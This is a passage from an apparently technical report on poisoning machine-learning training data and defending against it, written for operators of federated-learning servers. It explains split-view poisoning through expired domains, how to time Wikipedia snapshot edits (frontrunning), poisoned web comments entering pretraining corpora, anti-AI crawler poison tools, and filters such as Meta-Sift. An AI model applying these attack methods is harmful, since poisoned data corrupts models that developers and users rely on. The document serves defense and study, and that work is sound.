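They found that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for at most $60 a year. The table shows how much of several datasets $1,000 would have bought. The shares are lower limits, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Dataset | Released | Images on expired domains | Share obtainable for $1,000 | Number of images |
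|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 0.29% | 0.01% | 230,000 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | 0.10% | 750,000 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | 0.05% | 200,000 |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 1.19% | 0.12% | 14,000 |
| CC3M | 2018 | 1.04% | 0.08% | 2,600 |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 3.70% | 0.17% | 4,400 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 600 |
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 190 |

Older datasets tend to be more exposed because more of their domains have expired, but a new dataset can be vulnerable when it is released. When COYO-700M came out in August 2022, an attacker could have bought expired domains hosting 0.1% of its data for less than $1,000. Its curators had spent nearly a year collecting the addresses, and some domains expired in the meantime.

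The attack only affects people who download the images after the domain changes hands. To see how many people do, the researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset, logged the requests, and answered each with an error message. They counted more than 800 downloads in six months.

The new owner of a domain cannot change the captions, but replacing an image has the same effect as changing its label. For example, the owner could replace the image in an entry labeled "speed limit" with the stickered stop sign from the earlier backdoor example.

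Carlini and colleagues tested the effect by training a model on LAION-400M to match images with captions. For each of ten targets, they chose 1,000 entries (0.00025% of the dataset) whose captions contained a particular word, such as "apple", and replaced the images with copies of one unrelated picture. The trained model classified the picture as the chosen object for 60% of the targets. They also put harmless pictures under captions that the dataset's index marks as unsafe, and a safety filter for the image generator Stable Diffusion flagged the pictures in about 90% of cases. All the replaced images came from domains that cost $1,000 or less in total, and the researchers altered only their own copy of the dataset. Ten targets is a small sample, and each attack aimed to change how the model treated one known picture, which is much easier than lowering its overall accuracy.

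### Frontrunning poisoning

Developers who train models on Wikipedia normally use its regular snapshots rather than the live site. In frontrunning poisoning, the attacker edits an article just before the snapshot program copies it, and the snapshot keeps the edit even if someone reverts it soon afterward. The timing matters because Wikipedia editors often revert vandalism within minutes, whereas someone who buys a domain controls it for as long as they keep paying.

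English Wikipedia starts a snapshot on the 1st and 20th of each month, and copying all the articles takes nearly a day. Several programs work in parallel, each going through its share of the articles in a fixed order at almost the same speed every time. An article whose turn came nine hours after the start of the last snapshot will come up about nine hours after the start of the next one:

t ≈ t₀ + (t′ − t₀′)

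Here t is the time when the program will copy the article and t₀ is the time when the snapshot starts, while t′ and t₀′ are the same times for the previous snapshot. Wikimedia, the organization that runs Wikipedia, publishes the start times. An attacker can estimate t′ by checking which edits the previous snapshot included. Most of the researchers' predictions of t were within about 30 minutes of their best later estimate.

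A malicious edit is most likely to end up in the snapshot if it is made just before the article is captured, because editors then have little time to revert it. About 32% of reversions came more than an hour after the edit. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker with the best timing could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. For 35 other languages, the estimates ranged from about 1% to 25%, and most were higher than for English. The researchers did not edit any articles themselves. They made cautious assumptions about timing and allowed only one attempt per article, but they did not account for edit limits and blocked accounts, which would stop anyone from tampering with millions of articles.

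Those limits would do much less to protect a small trusted dataset. The 6.5% is also the average chance that a single well-timed edit gets into the snapshot. Suppose a server uses 100 Wikipedia articles to judge clients and an attacker knows which ones. If the attacker edits 20 of them and the outcomes are independent, there is a 74% chance that at least one edit gets into the snapshot.

### A small sample from a large index

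An operator who needs only 100 trusted images will usually avoid the poison in a large dataset by luck. Suppose an attacker controls 0.05% of the index, as $1,000 would have bought for LAION-400M. The chance that a random sample of n entries includes at least one of the attacker's is

1 − (1 − 0.0005)ⁿ

The chance of drawing at least one poisoned image is about 5% for a sample of 100 and 39% for a sample of 1,000. One is enough to matter in the sample of 100, as the earlier ranking example showed. The sample of 1,000 would need two to exceed the 0.15% at which the ranking by loss changed, which happens about 9% of the time.

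An attacker who doesn't care which server is affected has better odds. If 50 operators each draw 100 entries from the same index, there is a 92% chance that at least one gets a poisoned image.

Most operators also need particular kinds of images, which helps an attacker who buys domains hosting images with suitable captions. Suppose 20,000 captions in the index mention stop signs and the attacker controls 1,000 of those entries. These entries are a tiny part of the whole index but 5% of the stop signs. A server that draws ten stop signs at random then has about a 40% chance of getting at least one poisoned image.

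Random sampling protects the server only if outsiders cannot predict the sample. An operator might take the first 100 entries, use a subset that another research group has published, or release the code with the seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices. Anyone can then work out which 100 addresses the server will visit and check whether any of their domains are for sale. Since 0.71% of LAION-400M's images are on expired domains, a known set of 100 entries has about a 51% chance of including at least one such image. For VGG Face, the chance is 98%. Not every expired domain is for sale, but the attacker may need to buy only one. When the sample was unpredictable, $1,000 worth of domains gave the attacker only a 5% chance of controlling any of its entries.

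Operators can prevent this by using a fresh random seed and keeping it secret until the download is complete. If they store the images, they can publish the list afterward so that others can check how they chose it. Downloading the images again from the published addresses would give an attacker another opportunity to poison them.

The operator should check the stored files rather than open the image addresses in a web browser, because the browser may show different images from the ones downloaded. One widely used download program, img2dataset, identified itself the same way on every request, and such requests made up 77% of the traffic to the researchers' domains. A malicious domain owner could send poisoned images to that program and the original pictures to everyone else.

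### What a content hash can prove

The standard protection against split-view poisoning is a cryptographic hash, a short code that a program computes from a file. With a method such as SHA-256, changing even one pixel gives a different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same code. The curator publishes each image's address and hash. The downloader computes the hash of each file it receives and discards the file if its hash doesn't match the published one.

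Hash checks also reject images that have changed harmlessly. Websites often resize, crop and recompress their pictures, which alters the hash. Carlini and colleagues compared the original images of CC3M, downloaded in 2018, with what the same addresses returned in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes. Rejecting the rest would shrink the dataset by two thirds. The maintainers of LAION-400M made their hashes optional for this reason.

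Losing the images that fail the check matters much less for a trusted dataset. An operator who needs 1,000 images can draw them from the 1.1 million that match, so there is little reason to accept one that fails. The matching images may be somewhat unrepresentative, since they come from sites that don't change their pictures, so the operator should at least compare their class balance with that of the full index.

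A perceptual hash gives similar codes to images that look alike, so it tolerates harmless changes. COYO-700M includes perceptual hashes, but they offer little protection against an attacker, who can adjust a poisoned image until its code matches the original's. Clean-label poison may not need much adjustment, because its changes are already faint.

Cryptographic hashes protect only users who check them. FaceScrub and PubFig both provide hashes, but when researchers examined the six most popular download scripts for each dataset, only one script per dataset checked them. The hashes originally released with LAION-5B covered each image's URL and caption but not the image itself, so they could not detect a replaced image.

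A matching SHA-256 hash proves only that the file has not changed since someone computed the hash. If an attacker posted a poisoned image before the curator indexed it, the hash matches the poisoned file. The same can happen if an attacker takes over a domain while the curator is still collecting data and the curator computes the hashes at the end. Hashes added to an old dataset protect only against changes made after the maintainer downloaded the files used to compute them. A hash of a Wikipedia snapshot would confirm that the download is complete and unaltered, but the snapshot could still contain malicious edits made before it was taken.

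### Changing when and how snapshots happen

Frontrunning depends on knowing when Wikipedia will copy an article, so Wikipedia could make frontrunning harder by copying articles in random order. Carlini and colleagues calculate that spreading the copying evenly over 24 hours would protect 89.5% of articles, given that editors take 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism. The estimate assumes that the attacker doesn't use more accounts to restore the edit each time editors revert it.

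Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot for a day before release and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Editors would then have a day instead of five minutes to catch bad edits, and would revert 90% of them in time instead of 50%. Neither change would help much with rarely visited articles, languages with few editors, or edits that look correct.

A server operator can check a Wikipedia snapshot for bad edits without waiting for Wikipedia to change its process. Wikipedia publishes the time of every edit, so the operator can take a snapshot that is several weeks old and look up what happened to the chosen articles afterward. If an editor has since reverted the version in the snapshot, the operator can drop the article or use the corrected text. Checking 100 articles this way would take little work, though checking the whole encyclopedia would take a lot. Like a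 delayed snapshot, this method catches only edits that somebody noticed.

### Provenance records

A provenance record documents where each example came from and what happened to it. For a trusted dataset, it could include the web address, download time, SHA-256 hash, source of the label, and any later changes and who made them. If the operator learns months later that an attacker took over a website, they can use the record to find which examples to delete and when the server began using them.

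The operator can also add the date each domain last changed owners. Carlini and colleagues used these dates to look for real attacks by finding sites that had both a new owner and altered images since the dataset's release. The same test could filter a trusted dataset, and with a few hundred addresses the operator could reasonably reject every domain with a new owner. The test produces some false alarms. Two domains in CC3M seemed to have new owners and altered images, but the original owners had only let the registration lapse temporarily, and the sites had recompressed their pictures. The test would also miss an attacker who hacks a site or owned it from the start.

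Government agencies now recommend records of this kind. *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency issued with other agencies, covers the data used to train and operate AI systems. The law firm Alston & Bird (2025) summarizes the guidance as requiring provenance checks, digital signatures and source authentication for every outside dataset. A digital signature is a code that shows who released a file and whether anyone has altered it since. Periop Leader (2025), a news site, reports that the agencies also tell users of outside data to verify hashes and use content credentials, which record a file's origin and edits.

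A signature prevents an attacker from replacing the curator's list with a false one. Like a hash, though, it doesn't show that the listed images are clean, and even a careful curator can sign a list that already contains poisoned ones. An insider who plants poisoned images could also invent a harmless source for them in the record.

### Evidence of exposure and real attacks

Hash checks have spread, but not to all datasets. After the researchers notified them, the maintainers added SHA-256 image hashes to six datasets: CC3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and three parts of LAION-5B. The researchers also added an option to img2dataset that checks the hashes. But three datasets that appeared in 2023, after the attack was public, had no hashes. A search found no later count, so it is unclear how common the checks are in 2026. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from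 a US research program on backdoors, still says that securing web-scale datasets will need to become a priority.

The search also found no confirmed case of split-view or frontrunning poisoning by a real attacker. In CC3M, Carlini and colleagues found one domain with both a new owner and visibly different images, and the owner was a speculator who showed an advertisement at every address. In LAION-400M, about 180 million images had changed by August 2022. The researchers checked a few thousand of the affected domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and none looked malicious. This is evidence against large attacks before late 2022, but a careful attacker who changed a few hundred images could have gone unnoticed.

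Some people deliberately put faulty data on the web, and some of it reaches public datasets. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) traced the output of tools that opponents of AI companies use against crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. One tool, Poison Fountain, generates text and code with deliberate errors. Website owners can forward crawlers' requests to it, so crawlers receive the faulty material while human visitors should see the normal site. Another tool, Nepenthes, traps crawlers in an endless series of nonsense pages.

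In its crawls from January to June 2026, Common Crawl, a public web archive that many AI developers use, stored 564 different documents from three sites running such tools, all owned by the tools' developers. The researchers also found one Nepenthes page when they searched more than 443 million documents from FineWeb, a public training dataset. A random sample of 100 documents would almost certainly miss that page. The study did not train any models on the material, so it shows that such data get into public datasets but not that they harm models.

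Poison Fountain differs from split-view poisoning because nobody replaced content that a curator had already indexed. It returns a different response to every request, so a hash check would reject its pages if the dataset were only a list of addresses. But Common Crawl stores the pages themselves, so a hash of its stored copy would match even though the content is poisoned. Standard filters may not help either. Zhang and colleagues found errors in 66.5% of the Poison Fountain code they examined by hand, yet 93.6% of its code passed a public filter for training data, compared with 95.0% of ordinary GitHub code.

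Attackers can also add text to websites that belong to other people. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a malicious comment on a public page would end up in training data. They simulated the comments in their own copies of the pages. Of about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, 3.4% had a comment section. The inserted comment survived the conversion of the page to plain text 71.9% of the time, and 5.5% of those pages passed the filters that developers use to select training data. The chance for a random page is the product:

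0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

To get 250 poisoned documents into the final dataset, an attacker would therefore have to try to post comments on about 190,000 pages, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated commenting. The 0.13% is an upper limit because it assumes an attempt on every page, and some sites would block or delete the comments. Still, it is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent training dataset.

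If a page with a poisoned comment entered a server's trusted dataset, neither a hash nor a record of the domain's owner would reveal it. The site still belongs to its rightful owner, and the comment is already there when the crawler makes its first copy. The operator would have to find the poison in the text or compare the page with other sources.

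## How pure trusted data must be and whether inspection can achieve it

Poisoned content can come from a legitimate site with a matching hash, so an operator also has to inspect the examples. How thorough the inspection must be depends on how much poison the defense can tolerate. The tolerances given so far for trust scores and rankings are calculations, but researchers have measured the tolerance of several centralized defenses that also rely on a small clean dataset, which they call a base set.

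### Five defenses with poisoned base sets

Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*, added poisoned examples to the base sets of five defenses, each of which uses its base set differently:

- The frequency detector looks for poisoned images. It learns from the base set, and from copies with artificial triggers, to recognize the fine-grained traces that triggers leave.
- MNTD checks whether a finished model has a backdoor. It uses the base set to train 256 clean models and 256 backdoored ones, then learns to tell the two groups apart.
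- Neural Cleanse and I-BAU remove backdoors. Each reconstructs a likely trigger, adds it to some correctly labeled images from the base set, and trains the model on them so that it stops responding to the trigger.
- MW-Net limits the harm from wrong labels. It gives each training example a weight, chosen so that the resulting model does well on the base set.

| Defense | Poisoned examples in the base set | Measure | Clean base set | Poisoned base set | Random guessing or no defense |
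|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector | 1 of 100 | Poisoned images caught | 99.95% | 3.11% | 50% |
| MNTD | 10 of 1,000 | Chance of ranking a backdoored model as more suspicious than a clean one | 99.92% | 62.78% | 50% |
| I-BAU | 8 of 1,000 | Backdoor success rate | 12.58% | 81.82% | 97.4% |
| Neural Cleanse | 30 of 1,000 | Backdoor success rate | 18.83% | 62.67% | 97.4% |
| MW-Net | 20 of 100 | Model accuracy | 91.18% | 81.84% | 69.99% |

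According to the paper's abstract, performance drops dramatically with less than 1% poison, but only the I-BAU test used a poison rate that low. MW-Net still beat training without a defense by 12 percentage points when 20% of its base set was mislabeled. These results cover only one contamination rate per defense, so they don't show the rate at which each defense starts to fail.

The frequency detector's figure of 3.11% may depend on which image got into the base set. In a later experiment in the same paper, the researchers drew the 100 images at random from data that was 5% poisoned, so about five were probably poisoned. The detector then caught 45% of poisoned images with the same type of trigger, compared with 89% when the base set was clean. Across four other triggers, it caught between 0.2% and 53%. The detector was unreliable in every case, but having more poisoned images in the base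 set did not always make it worse.

### Why some defenses are more sensitive

One image was probably enough to disable the frequency detector because all the poisoned images in that attack carried the same trigger. A triggered image in the base set trains the detector to treat that trigger as clean. In MNTD, a poisoned base set presumably plants the backdoor in the models used as clean examples, which makes them harder to tell apart from the backdoored examples.

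I-BAU and Neural Cleanse can be compared directly because both were tested against the same attack on the same traffic sign dataset. Eight poisoned images did more damage to I-BAU than 30 did to Neural Cleanse. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to I-BAU adding its reconstructed trigger to fewer base set images. Those images train the model to ignore the trigger, so when there are fewer of them, a few poisoned images that train it to respond to the trigger can outweigh them.

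The wrong labels in MW-Net's test were random, so its greater tolerance is consistent with the earlier point that random labeling errors partly cancel out. The experiment did not examine whether targeted relabeling does more damage.

### Which federated steps these results apply to

All five experiments used centralized learning. Backdoor removal applies most directly to federated learning, because a server can run Neural Cleanse or I-BAU on the global model without seeing any client data. The server would use its trusted dataset as the base set, so poison should do similar harm. However, the poisoned images in these experiments carried the same trigger as the model's backdoor, so an attacker with malicious clients would again have to coordinate the poison with the backdoor. MNTD could also check a global model for backdoors, with the same weakness.

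Fine-tuning the global model on the trusted dataset is another close match, because the server trains directly on any poison in the data. The earlier experiments with poisoned synthetic data showed that repeated server-side training can preserve a backdoor in a federated model, though at contamination rates much higher than 0.8%.

MW-Net loosely resembles defenses that weight client updates by their loss on validation data. The frequency detector could screen candidates for the trusted dataset, but not the clients' own data.

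Standard FLTrust differs from all five defenses because it uses g0 only to weight and rescale client updates, so the I-BAU result does not mean that 0.8% poison would defeat it. MW-Net's tolerance of 20% wrong labels does not mean that FLTrust would tolerate as much either, because by the earlier derivation a much smaller share could reverse g0 once the model is accurate.

### What human inspectors notice

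To test how well people can spot poisoned data, Zeng and colleagues recruited 48 professional annotators from three data-labeling companies. They prepared 16 sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and poisoned 10% of each set with a different attack. Three people inspected each set, and nobody inspected more than one. A web page displayed each image with its label, and the annotator decided whether the image was clean and matched the label.

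| What the attack changed | Number of attacks | Poisoned images missed | Contamination rate after removing flagged images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 1 | 8% | 1.0% |
| Label and image | 10 | 11% | 1.3% |
| Image only (clean-label) | 5 | over 86% | about 9.5% |

The last column is calculated from the paper's figures, including the 9% of clean images that annotators wrongly flagged. Inspection removed most images with changed labels, but the 1.3% that remained in the middle group is more than the 0.8% that disabled I-BAU. Inspection hardly reduced clean-label poison. The annotators did only slightly better than someone flagging a tenth of the images at random, who would have missed 90% of the poison.

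*Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) reports a similar result with images larger than those in CIFAR-10, whose 32-pixel width may have made small changes hard to see. The attack adds the trigger while an image generator is partway through producing an image, so that the remaining steps make the trigger less visible. Twenty people learned what triggers typically look like and then tried to pick the one poisoned image in each group of five. They chose wrongly 80.2% of the time, compared with 80% for random guessing.

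The researchers tested only their own attack, and others may be easier to spot. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), a comparison of poisoning attacks, found that some attacks described as clean-label produce images that do not look clean to a person.

### Filters that do worse than chance

Software can measure differences that people cannot see. Zeng and colleagues tested five existing methods that need no clean data. They used each method to score CIFAR-10 images for suspiciousness, then kept the 100 least suspicious in each class. The table gives the share of clean images among the 100 kept from the attacker's target class.

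| Attack | Random choice | Best filter | Worst filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats labeled as dogs | 83% | 93% | 69% |
| Narcissus, a clean-label backdoor | 90% | 94% | 0% |
| Poison Frogs, a clean-label attack on one chosen image | 90% | 92% | 73% |
| BadNets, a visible trigger with a changed label | 67% | 76% | 62% |

No filter was best against all four attacks, and every filter did worse than random choice against at least one. The 0% result came from a filter that reconstructs a typical image of each class from a trained model and keeps the images closest to it. Narcissus alters images to make a model associate them more strongly with the target class. This probably made the poisoned dog images look more typical than the unaltered ones, so the filter kept only poisoned images.

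Another filter treats a low loss early in training as suspicious, because models often learn backdoors quickly. But wrong labels cause high losses, so the filter tends to keep mislabeled images. When 20% of all labels were wrong at random, about 90% of the images it kept were mislabeled.

An attacker can also design poison to pass a particular filter. Koh and colleagues did this for filters that discard examples far from the center of their class. A few poisoned examples barely move that center, so the attacker can estimate the filter's limit and calculate the most harmful examples that stay within it.

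### How Meta-Sift selects clean examples

Zeng and colleagues then developed Meta-Sift, which tries to find a small clean subset instead of catching all the poison. It rests on the idea that a model trained only on clean data will have a high loss on poisoned data. The method therefore looks for the split of the dataset that makes this loss as high as possible. If B is the part used for training, the problem is to choose B so as to

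maximize Σ L(θ(B), z) over all examples z outside B

where L is the loss and θ(B) is the model that fits B best. B must contain the same number of examples from each class and at least half of the dataset, on the assumption that most of the data are clean.

Finding the best split by trial would mean training a model for every possible split, and even 100 examples can be split in half in about 10²⁹ ways. Meta-Sift therefore replaces the choice between in and out with a weight vᵢ between 0 and 1 for each example. It seeks the weights that

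maximize Σ (1 − vᵢ) L(θ(v), zᵢ)

where θ(v) is now the model that minimizes Σ vᵢ L(θ, zᵢ). An example with a weight near 1 counts mostly toward training, and one with a weight near 0 counts mostly toward the test. Because the weights can change gradually, the method can improve them in small steps, as in ordinary training.

A small neural network calculates each weight from the example's loss, so the method does not have to adjust thousands of weights separately. Training begins with one pass through the data in which every example has a weight of 1. In a second pass, the method repeats three steps for each small batch:

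1. It makes a trial update to the model using the current weights.
2. It adjusts the weighting network to increase the loss on the examples with low weights.
3. It returns to the model as it was before the trial and updates it with the new weights.

The result depends partly on chance, so Meta-Sift repeats the training five times. It then randomly crops, rotates, flips and blurs each image, gets a weight for it from each of the five trained versions, and averages the five weights. The images with the highest averages in each class form the clean subset. In a test on CIFAR-10 with a visible trigger, one version could select 1,550 images without including any poisoned ones, five versions could select 5,170, and ten could select only slightly more, 5,330.

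Meta-Sift selected about 1,000 images in each main test, and none were poisoned in any of the 59 combinations of attack and dataset. Selection took about 500 seconds on CIFAR-10 with a graphics processor. Three of the five older filters needed 5,411 seconds just to train the model they rely on, but the other two were faster than Meta-Sift. I-BAU worked as well with the selected images as with a clean base set, reducing the backdoor's success rate to 11%.

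The method can reliably select only about 5% of a dataset, and it needs most examples in each class to be clean. It still worked when 40% of the targeted class was poisoned. At 50%, between 12% and 32% of the images it selected from the affected classes were poisoned.

### Whether poison always stands out

Meta-Sift assumes that poison differs from clean data in a way that raises the loss. This is plausible for wrong labels but less certain for clean-label poison. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) showed that without assumptions about the structure of the data, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a naturally occurring feature. For example, if a tenth of the dogs in a dataset wear red collars, an inspector cannot tell from the images alone whether an attacker chose those dogs for their collars.

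An attacker who hides the poison better may have to accept a weaker effect. *Pick your Poison* (2023) found that more effective attacks were easier to detect, although its detectors examined finished models rather than individual images. A test of Meta-Sift showed a similar trade-off. To evade the method, poisoned images were altered until a model trained on clean data had almost no loss on them, but Meta-Sift still selected none of them. The disguise also ruined two of the three attacks, with the success rate of Narcissus falling from 100% to 6%. The third attack, which used a visible trigger, still worked 89% of the time, so the test shows that Meta-Sift can exclude one attack that is both disguised and effective.

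A search found no later attack designed to defeat Meta-Sift, but another group reports failures against ordinary attacks. In *Secure Transfer Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested it for users who take a pretrained image model and train only the last few layers. They poisoned one class of traffic signs by blending a faint pattern into the images and changing their labels, then used Meta-Sift to select about 1% of the class.

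| Share of the class that was poisoned | Images selected | Poisoned images among them | Number expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 15% | 26 | 3 | 3.9 |
| 20% | 28 | 9 | 5.6 |
| 25% | 30 | 16 | 7.5 |
| 30% | 32 | 9 | 9.6 |

Judging by these signs, Meta-Sift did no better than random choice. Zhang and colleagues found that clean and poisoned examples blend together when only the last layers are trained, which undermines several methods of telling them apart. They propose selecting images that belong to the largest cluster of their class in several layers of the model and keep the same neighbors from layer to layer. The selection was completely clean in 212 of 225 tests. They had an interest in showing that their method was better, but their results suggest a risk for federated servers, because an operator with little data would probably also start from a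 pretrained model and train only part of it.

Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, used Meta-Sift in reverse, discarding the 1,000 lowest-ranked of 50,000 images. This removed between 24 and 105 of the 500 clean-label poisons on average, depending on the attack, while random removal would have caught ten. Poison was more common at the bottom of the ranking, but most of it ranked higher, which shows that Meta-Sift rates much clean-label poison as fairly normal. This does not contradict the original results, because Meta-Sift normally selects images from the top of the ranking.

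Choosing the examples that a model fits best can also exclude clean but unusual ones, such as dogs of a rare breed, because these can have a high loss too. The selected dataset may then consist mainly of typical cases. This matters little for removing a backdoor, but in federated learning it could lead the server to give low scores to honest clients with unusual data.

### Checking a dataset of only 100 examples

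A root dataset of 100 examples is too small for most of these filters. With ten images per class, a single poisoned image makes up a tenth of the class average. Meta-Sift would have very little data to train on, and 5% of the dataset would be five images. The operator can instead collect a much larger pool, run the filter on it, and choose the 100 examples from those the filter selects. Meta-Sift's published tests used at least 12,000 images, so a pool of 10,000 or more would be closer to the tested sizes. Poisoned images must still be a minority in every class, which is hard to guarantee if anyone can contribute.

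One person can review all 100 examples in less than two hours at one minute each, so several reviewers can check the whole dataset independently. Suppose it contains five poisoned examples, and the operator removes everything that at least one reviewer flags. The table uses the miss rates from the annotator study and assumes that reviewers' mistakes are independent.

| Reviewers | Chance that a wrong label remains | Chance that clean-label poison remains | Clean examples lost |
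|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | over 99% | 9% |
| 2 | 3% | over 99% | 17% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 99% | 25% |

Real reviewers would tend to overlook the same difficult images, so these chances are too optimistic. But reviewers might do better with 100 images than the annotators did with 1,000. The lost examples are easy to replace if the operator has a larger pool, but the replacements need the same review. If the reviewers wrongly flag certain kinds of images more often, removing those images will also make the dataset less representative.

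A pretrained model can also inspect the data, since it can assess a single image without comparing it with the rest of the dataset. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) uses CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to measure how well each image fits its label. The full defense, which also retrains the suspect model, reduced backdoor success to 12% or less in 50 of 51 tests on large datasets. The failure was against an attack on photographs of house numbers, where CLIP recognized only 13% of the digits. Operators should therefore first check that the outside model is good at the task. Even a good model is unlikely to flag clean-label poison, because the label fits the image. To find it, the defense uses a second model trained on the suspect data, which would be difficult to train on a trusted dataset of 100 examples.

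The server can also use its current global model to find the examples with the highest loss, which reviewers can examine first. Some of these may be legitimate rare cases, so the operator shouldn't delete examples just because their loss is high. If malicious clients have already planted a backdoor in the model, a triggered image with the attacker's label will have a low loss, so a saved model from before untrusted clients joined would be a safer choice.

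If reviewers find poisoned examples, they can use them to look for more. Han and colleagues' method starts with 22 checked images, two clean ones from each of ten classes and two known to be poisoned. It compares every other image with these 22 and removes those that resemble the poisoned ones more than the clean ones. Against three clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10, it found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images on average and removed fewer than 1,000 images in total. Against four backdoor attacks, it reduced success rates from 90–94% to 13–46%.

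The researchers did not test what happens if one of the supposedly clean images is poisoned, but the scoring formula gives some idea. An image's score is the share of the total similarity weight that belongs to the known poisons. The method removes images that score at least 0.5. Suppose an unchecked poison is equally similar to all the poisoned images among the 22 and has almost nothing in common with the others. If the supposedly clean images are all clean, its score is close to 1. If one of them is poisoned, the score falls to about 2/3, which is still enough for removal. If two are, it falls to 0.5 or slightly less, and the method starts to miss poison.

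The operator could also clean images instead of removing them, by running every image through a program that regenerates it and, ideally, removes hidden triggers. In the study of generated images, this reduced the backdoor's success rate only from 98% to 78% on a small version of CIFAR-10. The results on two other datasets were similar.

Clean-label poison is the hardest kind to find, but it may also do less damage to the scoring of clients. An image of a dog with a faint trigger and the label "dog" should push g0 in much the same direction as any other dog image. In a validation dataset, an honest model and a backdoored one would both classify it correctly, so it would hardly change their ranking. This is an inference, and it holds only if the changes do not confuse honest models. Some clean-label attacks alter an image so that a model treats it as a member of another class. An honest model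 could have a high loss on such an image even though every reviewer considers it correctly labeled.

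## Redundant sources and limits on the power of trusted data

Inspection misses most clean-label poison and some wrong labels, so an operator should plan for a trusted dataset that passes every check but is still corrupt. The two remaining safeguards are to draw trusted data from several sources and to limit how much any one source can affect training.

### One reference update per source

Suppose an operator has three root datasets of 100 examples each, one made by staff, one from invited users and one from a public collection. If the server merges them and an attacker has mislabeled every example in one, a third of the merged labels are wrong. By the earlier derivation, this reverses g0 once the model gives the true class a probability above 0.67.

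The server can instead compute a separate reference update from each dataset, starting from the same model and taking the same number of training steps. It then compares the three updates by cosine similarity. To combine them, it can take the median value for each parameter, or drop the update that least resembles the others and average the rest.

For example, suppose the two clean datasets give the updates (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2) and the corrupt one gives (−5, −3). The plain average is (−1, −1), which gives an honest client that sends (1, 0) a trust score of zero. The median is (1, −0.2), which gives the same client a score of 0.98. Dropping the outlier also works here, because the two clean updates have a similarity of 0.92 with each other, while the corrupt one has similarities of −0.94 and −0.74 with them.

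The median tolerates one corrupt source out of three, two out of five, and in general f out of 2f + 1. Up to that limit, the result for every parameter lies between values from clean sources. With only two sources, the server can detect a disagreement but can't tell which source is wrong. If the sources are validation datasets, the server can rank the clients on each dataset separately and use each client's median rank. These methods combine known rules, but none of the studies described here tests them on poisoned server data.

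Separate reference updates do not increase the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs. If a wrongly labeled example affects the update nine times as strongly as a correctly labeled one (k = 9), reversing g0 for the merged dataset takes 31 poisoned examples out of 300. Reversing two of the three separate updates takes 11 in each source, or 22 in total. Separate updates do force the attacker to compromise two sources, but that helps only if the second is hard to reach.

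Each source also has to supply a full-sized dataset. In a test reported in *FoggyTrust*, ten groups of clients split one root dataset of 100 handwritten digits, ten per group. Training slowed, and accuracy without an attack was 79%, compared with 96% when each group had its own 100 digits.

### Why independence matters more than the number of sources

If each source has a 10% chance of being corrupt, independently of the others, a majority of three is corrupt with probability

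3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

If the sources also share an upstream origin that fails 5% of the time and corrupts all of them when it does, the total failure probability for three sources rises from 2.8% to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.028, or about 7.7%.

| Number of sources | Majority corrupt, independent sources | Majority corrupt, shared origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 7.7% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.8% |
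| 7 | 0.3% | 5.3% |

Adding sources cannot bring the last column below 5%, so three independent sources are safer than seven with a common origin. Shared origins are easy to overlook. Two public datasets may link to the same websites, two labeling companies may hire the same freelancers, and one administrator may be able to change every file. The operator can look for such overlaps by searching provenance records for domains, contractors and accounts that appear under more than one source.

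Even when sources have nothing in common, their risks of being poisoned are not statistically independent, because an attacker who finds a method that works on one will try it on the next.

### Honest sources that disagree

Sources can differ even when no one has tampered with them. Assume again that training on one digit does not affect the others, and that the model is equally confident about all ten. The reference updates from two honest datasets, one balanced and one in which 60% of the images are 1s, then have a similarity of only 0.51. If 60% of the images in each dataset show a single digit, but that digit differs between the two, the similarity is 0.18.

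A backdoor can be much harder to notice. In the earlier example, a dataset with a trigger in 10% of its images had a similarity of 0.87 with clean data. If the three sources were a balanced clean dataset, the backdoored one and the honest one with too many 1s, a server that drops the outlier would drop the honest dataset and keep the backdoored one.

The median would remove the backdoor in this case because only one source pushes in the trigger's direction. But it also removes anything else that only one source contains. If just one of three hospitals treats a rare disease, the median discards most of what that hospital's data contribute on the disease, and the server may then give less weight to honest clients with such patients.

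Operators can reduce false alarms by giving every source the same number of examples per class before comparing them. They can also record how similar the sources normally are and look for changes, although this baseline is misleading if a source was corrupt from the start.

### Giving trusted data less say

Cao and colleagues suggest a "hierarchical root of trust", in which the root dataset consists of subsets with different levels of trust, and more trusted subsets have more influence. They leave this to future work and give no formula.

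A simple version would be a weighted average of the reference updates, which the server should first rescale to the same length. Without rescaling, at k = 9, a completely mislabeled dataset gives an update nine times as long as a clean one, so it reverses the average with a weight of just over 10%. After rescaling, it needs more than 50%. No source should therefore have half the weight or more, including the one the operator trusts most. That will often be the staff's own data, which insiders can reach and which may represent users poorly.

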